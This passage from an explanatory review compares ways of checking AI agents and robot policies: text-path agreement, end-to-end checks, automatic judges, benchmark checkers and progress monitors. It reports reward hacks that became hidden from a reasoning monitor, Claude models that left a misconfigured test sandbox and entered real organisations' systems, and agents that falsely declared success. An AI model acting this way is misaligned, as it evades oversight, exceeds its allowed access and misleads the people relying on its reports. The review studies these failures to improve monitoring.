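The researchers then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, a policy trained only for an accurate path generated text about slowing down but a path that sped up. Another policy, the published driving model Alpamayo 1.5, generated text about yielding but a path that steered without braking. Checking the text alone would miss both errors, which comparing it with the path would catch. The policy trained for agreement between text and path responded to the hazard in both, with the two properly linked, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement,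 but the difference is between about five scenes and three, so the low rates for every model are the more reliable finding.

Even full agreement between the justification and the path doesn't prove that the justification is faithful, because the policy could have chosen the path in some other way and generated a justification that happens to fit. This may not matter for a single action, since the car does the right thing if the path suits both the justification and the instruction. It matters when someone approves a plan in advance and doesn't check the actions that follow, because a plan that didn't produce the first action is a poor guide to the next.

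Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, like the key-value store that stored no values, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

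| | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

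Most of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end of the run, so reading it would have caught many of them. Google responds by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, which keeps it useful to readers. DeAction avoids the problem by ignoring the agent's reasoning and judging the click or command the agent is about to execute.

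## Checking the effect, and choosing where to check

A check that runs before an action has to predict the effect. After the action, a person or program can inspect the file, account or room directly. This inspection covers every translation between the request and the effect, but it may come too late to prevent harm. More than forty years ago, network designers faced a similar choice about where to put checks.

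### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and computer B reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. A disk may return wrong data, the software may copy a block badly, the memory may fail briefly, the network may lose or alter a packet, or either computer may crash partway through.

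A designer could reinforce every step. The alternative is a single check at the end:

1. Computer A keeps a checksum with the file, a short number calculated from its contents.
2. After the transfer, computer B reads the new copy back from its disk and recalculates the checksum.
3. Computer A compares the two numbers.
4. If they match, the transfer is complete. If they differ, the program starts again.

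The final check catches damage from any step, even when nobody anticipated the cause. Even a perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the five threats, so the program would still need the check. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the application at the endpoints can guarantee a correct transfer, and that checks in between mainly improve performance.

A network at M.I.T. showed what happens without the final check. It checked each packet on every hop between gateway computers, so programmers assumed their data arrived intact. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty machine swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

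Checks along the way can still save a lot of work. Suppose the network loses one packet in a hundred and the program checks only the finished file. A file of 100 packets arrives complete 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, so it needs about 2.7 attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would need about 23,000 attempts. If the network instead detects and resends each lost packet, sending the larger file takes only about 1,010 packets.

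The argument also applies to confirmations. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was little help to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. An agent's exit code or completed click is often this kind of confirmation, but the person wants to know whether the task is done.

### Where agents differ from file transfer

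File transfer is an unusually favorable case. The original file stays on computer A, so the program can compare the copy against it exactly and try again without losing anything. An agent may have no exact standard to check its result against and no safe way to retry.

The "original" that an agent's result should match is the person's intent. A program can't read intent from a disk as it can a file, so an automatic check has to compare the result with the request instead. The true endpoint is the person, who may not look at the result for weeks.

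Saltzer and colleagues warn that designers have to identify the endpoints carefully, using speech as an example. In a live call, the network should pass on slightly damaged sound without delay, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. With a recorded message, the listener can't ask, so accuracy matters more than speed. Similarly, an agent can act with more uncertainty while the person is watching than when it works overnight.

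Trying again can also do harm. If the confirmation of a payment gets lost, an agent that repeats the payment may pay twice. The network can't prevent this because the two requests look like separate messages, and only the application can recognize the repetition. When an effect can't be undone, such as erasing a drive, an early check saves work and is also the only kind of check that can prevent the loss.

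### Learning from failures after release

Krentsel and colleagues, who describe the requirement and model gaps, extend checking beyond a program's release. Their *assurance-revision loop* surrounds the usual cycle of coding and testing, and changes the requirements, the assumed environment or the tests when real use reveals a problem:

1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce the behavior.
2. Decide what has to change.
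3. Revise it.
4. Run the usual cycle of coding and testing again.
5. Release the new version gradually, with limits on who it affects, conditions for stopping and a tested way back.

The second step is a diagnosis, and each diagnosis leads to a different repair.

| Diagnosis | Meaning | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the program | It violates the stated requirements under the assumed conditions | Fix the program and add a test for the defect |
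| Requirement gap | The requirements allow behavior that the people responsible reject | Revise the requirements and test the new one |
| Model gap | Real conditions differ from the assumed ones in a way that matters | Revise the environment model, the tests or the safeguards |

For the key-value store that kept no values, the team would require the store to preserve whatever clients supply and would test it with unpredictable data. The team could also add a monitor that compares returned values with the ones written, and release the store to a small group first.

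A more serious case comes from Anthropic's testing. In three of 141,006 evaluation runs that the company reviewed, Claude models doing hacking exercises reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered real organizations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Krentsel and colleagues find a model gap, because the testers had assumed the environment was isolated, and a requirement gap, because nothing required the models to stop when the environment did not match its description. The fix is to verify isolation before each test and add that requirement. The problem occurred in about one run in 47,000, so a small trial would probably have missed it.

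Agents can sort logs, propose diagnoses and write monitors, but they have no authority to decide what counts as acceptable. Someone who can speak for the users has to judge surprising behavior, settle conflicts between requirements and approve a wider release. Krentsel and colleagues expect this kind of attention to become the scarce resource as code takes less effort to write. They also cite research on automation showing that operators left with only the rare, difficult cases lose the practice they need to handle them. Among other things, they suggest asking for the person's own judgment before showing the agent's recommendation.

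They have proposed the loop but have not tested it as a whole. It also improves only when somebody notices a failure. A monitor derived from the written requirements will have the same omissions, so the most damaging gaps may produce no alarm or complaint.

### Whether an agent knows it has finished

Reading the agent's own report takes the least effort of any outcome check. Zhou and colleagues found that screen agents often completed a plausible series of steps and declared success without checking that the exported file existed or that the program had saved the change. They don't give a separate figure for this error, because they counted each case under the navigation or workflow failure that accompanied it. A person who reads only the agent's final message would not notice the missing file.

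### Automatic judges

A separate model can judge the record of a run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how well an agent worked from whether the person got what they wanted. For example, an agent can do its part by finding the right product but be stopped by a login page before buying it. The paper's Universal Verifier scores both. It writes a list of criteria from the request alone, picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and searches separately for side effects that nobody requested, such as an added warranty.

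The table compares its verdicts on outcomes with human labels for 106 web tasks.

| Judge | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, with GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepted 1% of the failed runs on a second set of 140 tasks, but the researchers had used that set to develop the verifier, so the 8% is the fairer figure.

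Even 8% can be a lot if the agent usually fails. The published rates imply that the small agent in this test succeeded in about 17% of runs, so only around six in ten of the accepted runs were real successes. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the same error rates would make about 99% of acceptances correct but three quarters of rejections wrong. Better agents therefore make a judge's acceptances more reliable and its rejections less reliable, much as they increase the share of DeAction's alarms that are false.

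The human labels are uncertain too. The verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.53 to 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some disagreements were about intent, such as whether booking a table through OpenTable is acceptable when the person named Resy. After reading the verifier's reasoning, people changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures people had missed, although some people may have deferred to the verifier.

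*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges' verdicts depend on the request. People wrote pairs of similar instructions for desktop tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair matches each instruction with a competent recording of the wrong task. In one 115-step recording of a logo design, the coloring and export are fine, but the logo contains a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle.

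The judges were tested on the 528 recordings that were hardest for three other models. Some judges received the whole record at once, while others used tools to search it.

| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Mismatched runs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, whole record | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
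| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole record | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen. On the easier recordings, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6%. All these judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. People produced the runs, so the test does not include crashes, loops and other common agent failures.

Unrequested side effects were the hardest mismatches for judges to identify. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which the person in the recording posted a project update to a company-wide channel, which the swapped instruction did not request. Success can also be unclear to people. Lù and colleagues excluded 327 of the 850 correctly matched recordings because they could not resolve reviewers' concerns, even though the people who made the recordings had written the instructions.

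### Programs that check the final state

Many benchmarks use a short program instead of a judge, for instance to look for a value in a saved spreadsheet. Such a program gives the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed 160 runs and agreed with the programs' verdicts on 82.5% of them, and on 78.0% of the runs from OSWorld.

Some errors occur because the checking program accepts only one way of meeting the request. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people reviewed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified. One found 37 successful runs that the benchmark had marked as failures and the other found 35, with 34 in common. In one of these runs, the task description was ambiguous and the agent added a new column at D, but the test checked only C.

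*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends determining whether a failure is real before looking for its cause. A recorded failure may result from the agent's mistake, an error in the checking program, or an impossible task, and sometimes the evidence doesn't show which. Two language models disagreed about the verdict or category for 74 of the study's 150 runs.

### Watching a robot while it moves

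A robot's failure may be visible before the task ends, for example when the arm starts to shake or stops making progress. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built one detector for each kind of sign.

The first, STAC, watches the movements. A policy usually replaces an action chunk before the robot has finished it, so the old and new chunks both contain commands for the same moments. If the old chunk steers left around an obstacle and the new one steers right, the policy is behaving erratically. STAC samples many chunks each time, measures how far the old and new predictions differ, and adds up the differences:

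η = Σ *D*(old prediction, new prediction).

One detector raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, given a description of the task, a video of the run so far and the time limit.

When two simulated robots failed to close a box because they moved erratically, STAC caught 99% of the failures and the video model caught 77%. STAC caught only 44% of failures in which the robot moved steadily but did not complete the task. Using both raised this to 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. On a real robot that had to push a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures, the video model caught nine, and the combination caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

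Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, measure progress without a video model. They train a linear probe on successful runs to read from π0.5's internal states what fraction of the task remains. If a typical run takes μ seconds, the alarm score after *t* seconds is

*s* = (fraction remaining according to the probe) − (1 − *t*/μ).

Suppose a task normally takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of it should remain. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the robot is well behind schedule.

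The next table compares monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. The score is the chance that a failed run looks more alarming than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | What it watches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | Agreement between successive chunks | 0.477 |
| FIPER (ACE) | Uncertainty about the next movements | 0.793 |
| Robometer | Progress, from video | 0.779 |
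| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | Progress, from video | 0.922 |
| Progress probe | Progress, from internal states | 0.909 |
| SAFE-MLP | Learned signs of failure in internal states | 0.930 |

STAC probably did poorly because π0.5 often fails smoothly. Movement may still contain useful signal, since FIPER did slightly better than Robometer without extra training. SAFE-MLP and the further-trained Robometer also learned from 300 failed runs, whereas the progress probe needs only successful ones. The probe takes about 0.03 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 for Robometer.

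The probe's alarms often come late. With a threshold that allows false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

The results on a real robot are less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues report the best average for the progress probe, 0.78, but its scores on the six tasks average 0.72. They report an average of 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, which measures how unusual the internal states are, but its task scores average 0.76. The published averages may combine the runs differently, but the probe's lead is doubtful.

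The probe's worst score, 0.26, was for pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling them. A robot can pour on schedule and still spill, so an estimate of progress may not show that the robot violated a condition on how to do the task. But with only 20 runs per task, the figure is unreliable. A probe trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on it.

### When success hides a lost instruction

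A progress monitor might not trigger an alert when a robot delivers the wrong object smoothly and on time. Even a perfect check of the outcome can miss the underlying fault if testers give only the expected instruction.

Imagine two robots at a table with ketchup and milk. One follows instructions, while the other always puts the ketchup in the basket.

| Test | Robot that follows instructions | Robot that always takes ketchup |
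|---|---|---|
| "Put the ketchup in the basket," 100 times | 100 successes | 100 successes |
| "Put the milk in the basket," once | Success | Failure |

Suppose a tester starts with even odds on which robot is which. After 100 successes with the ketchup, the odds are still even, because both robots were certain to succeed. The tester can tell them apart with one request for milk. The policies in the fixed-scene tests behaved much like the second robot, despite high scores on their original tasks.

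The same problem occurs on a computer. If a program exports PDF files by default, an agent asked for a PDF will pass the check whether or not it used that part of the request. Asking for another format would show whether it did.

Lù and colleagues show that a finished run may reveal little by itself. When they withheld the instruction, one judge classified 98.9% of the correctly matched recordings as successful, and the same share of the swapped ones. A useful test therefore pairs each request with a similar one that requires a different result.

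### Comparing the places for a check

The possible checks differ in more than accuracy. A developer also has to consider when each one runs and what it needs to see.

| Place | Losses it can cover | Timing | Main cost | False alarms | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, reviewed by the person | Misread or incomplete requests | Before any action | The person's attention | Unnecessary questions | A readable plan and an available person |
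| One formal translation | Errors in that translation | Before the program runs | Building the validator | Correct translations it cannot confirm | Both versions and their exact meanings |
| Proposed action | Misread requests, bad plans and missed clicks | Before each action | Seconds per step | Most alarms, if errors are rare | The request, the action and the screen |
| Robot's movement | Erratic or stalled behavior | During the task | From under a millisecond to several seconds | 5% of successful runs at the probe's setting | The policy's outputs or internal states, or video |
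| Final state | Any loss after the request that leaves a trace | After the task | One review per task | About 31% of good runs for the Universal Verifier | The request, the result and usually the record |
| Real use | Any loss that someone notices | Days or months later | Harm to users and time to investigate | Complaints with other causes | Users, logs and authority to change the requirements |

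Only checks that involve a person can compare anything with the original intent. In translation validation, "correct" has an exact meaning, but the check covers only one step between the instruction and the action.

A developer can also check only where errors are common. When Zhang and colleagues gave advice only on the screens that agents found difficult, success on those screens rose by 18.1 percentage points, but advice on every screen did harm overall.

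### Two tasks with different best places

For example, an online shop's agent might change a price on the website, which is easy to undo, or send a supplier $5,000 by an irreversible transfer. An unnoticed wrong price might cost $100 in lost sales, while restoring the right price might cost $1. A payment to the wrong account would cost the full $5,000.

The shop can choose among four policies:

- It does not check.
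- Software checks the action beforehand, catching 77% of errors and flagging 7% of correct actions, roughly DeAction's rates.
- A person approves every action, which costs $2 each time and catches 95% of errors.
- Software checks the result afterwards, catching 92% of errors and flagging 31% of correct results, the Universal Verifier's rates on the 106 web tasks.

In this example, a person reviews each software alarm for $2 and always decides correctly, and running the software is free. The prices and the person's accuracy are invented, and the software's rates come from different tests, so the example shows only how the choice works.

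Let *p* be the chance of an error, *r* the share of errors the software catches, *f* its false-alarm rate, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *U* the cost of repairing one after the fact. The expected cost of a software check is

2[*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*] + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*,

plus *prU* if it runs afterwards. For the payment, repair is impossible, so *U* equals *L*.

With an error rate of 5%, checking the price afterwards raises an alarm in 34.05% of cases. The expected cost per action is about $1.13, made up of $0.68 for reviews, $0.05 for repairs and $0.40 for missed errors. The table gives all the expected costs per action.

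| Action and error rate | No check | Software before | Person before | Software after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, 5% | $5.00 | $1.36 | $2.25 | $1.13 |
| Price, 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.16 | $2.01 | $0.63 |
| Payment, 5% | $250.00 | $57.71 | $14.50 | $250.68 |
| Payment, 0.1% | $5.00 | $1.29 | $2.25 | $5.62 |

At a 5% error rate, the shop does best by checking price changes after the agent makes them and payments before it sends them. Checking a payment afterwards is worse than not checking it at all, since the shop pays for the review and still loses the money. If the agent improves until only one action in a thousand is wrong, price changes no longer need a check, and software can replace the person who approves payments.

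The choice of check also depends on the size of an irreversible loss. At a 5% error rate, skipping the check is cheapest for payments below about $5.50, a software check before the payment is cheapest up to about $199, and a person's approval is cheapest above that.

These results depend on the person paying attention. If they skim and catch only half the errors, their check on the $5,000 payment costs $127 on average at the 5% error rate, and the software does better. The calculation also leaves out errors in the request itself. If the shop's owner typed the wrong account number, software that compares the payment with the request will approve it, while a person who knows the supplier might notice the mistake.

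Sometimes the shop can change the task instead of the check. Krentsel and colleagues suggest letting agents work in copies of a system or through transactions that can be rolled back. If the bank holds each payment for an hour and canceling one costs $1, a check during that hour costs about $20.73 per payment instead of $250.68, because the errors it catches can be reversed.
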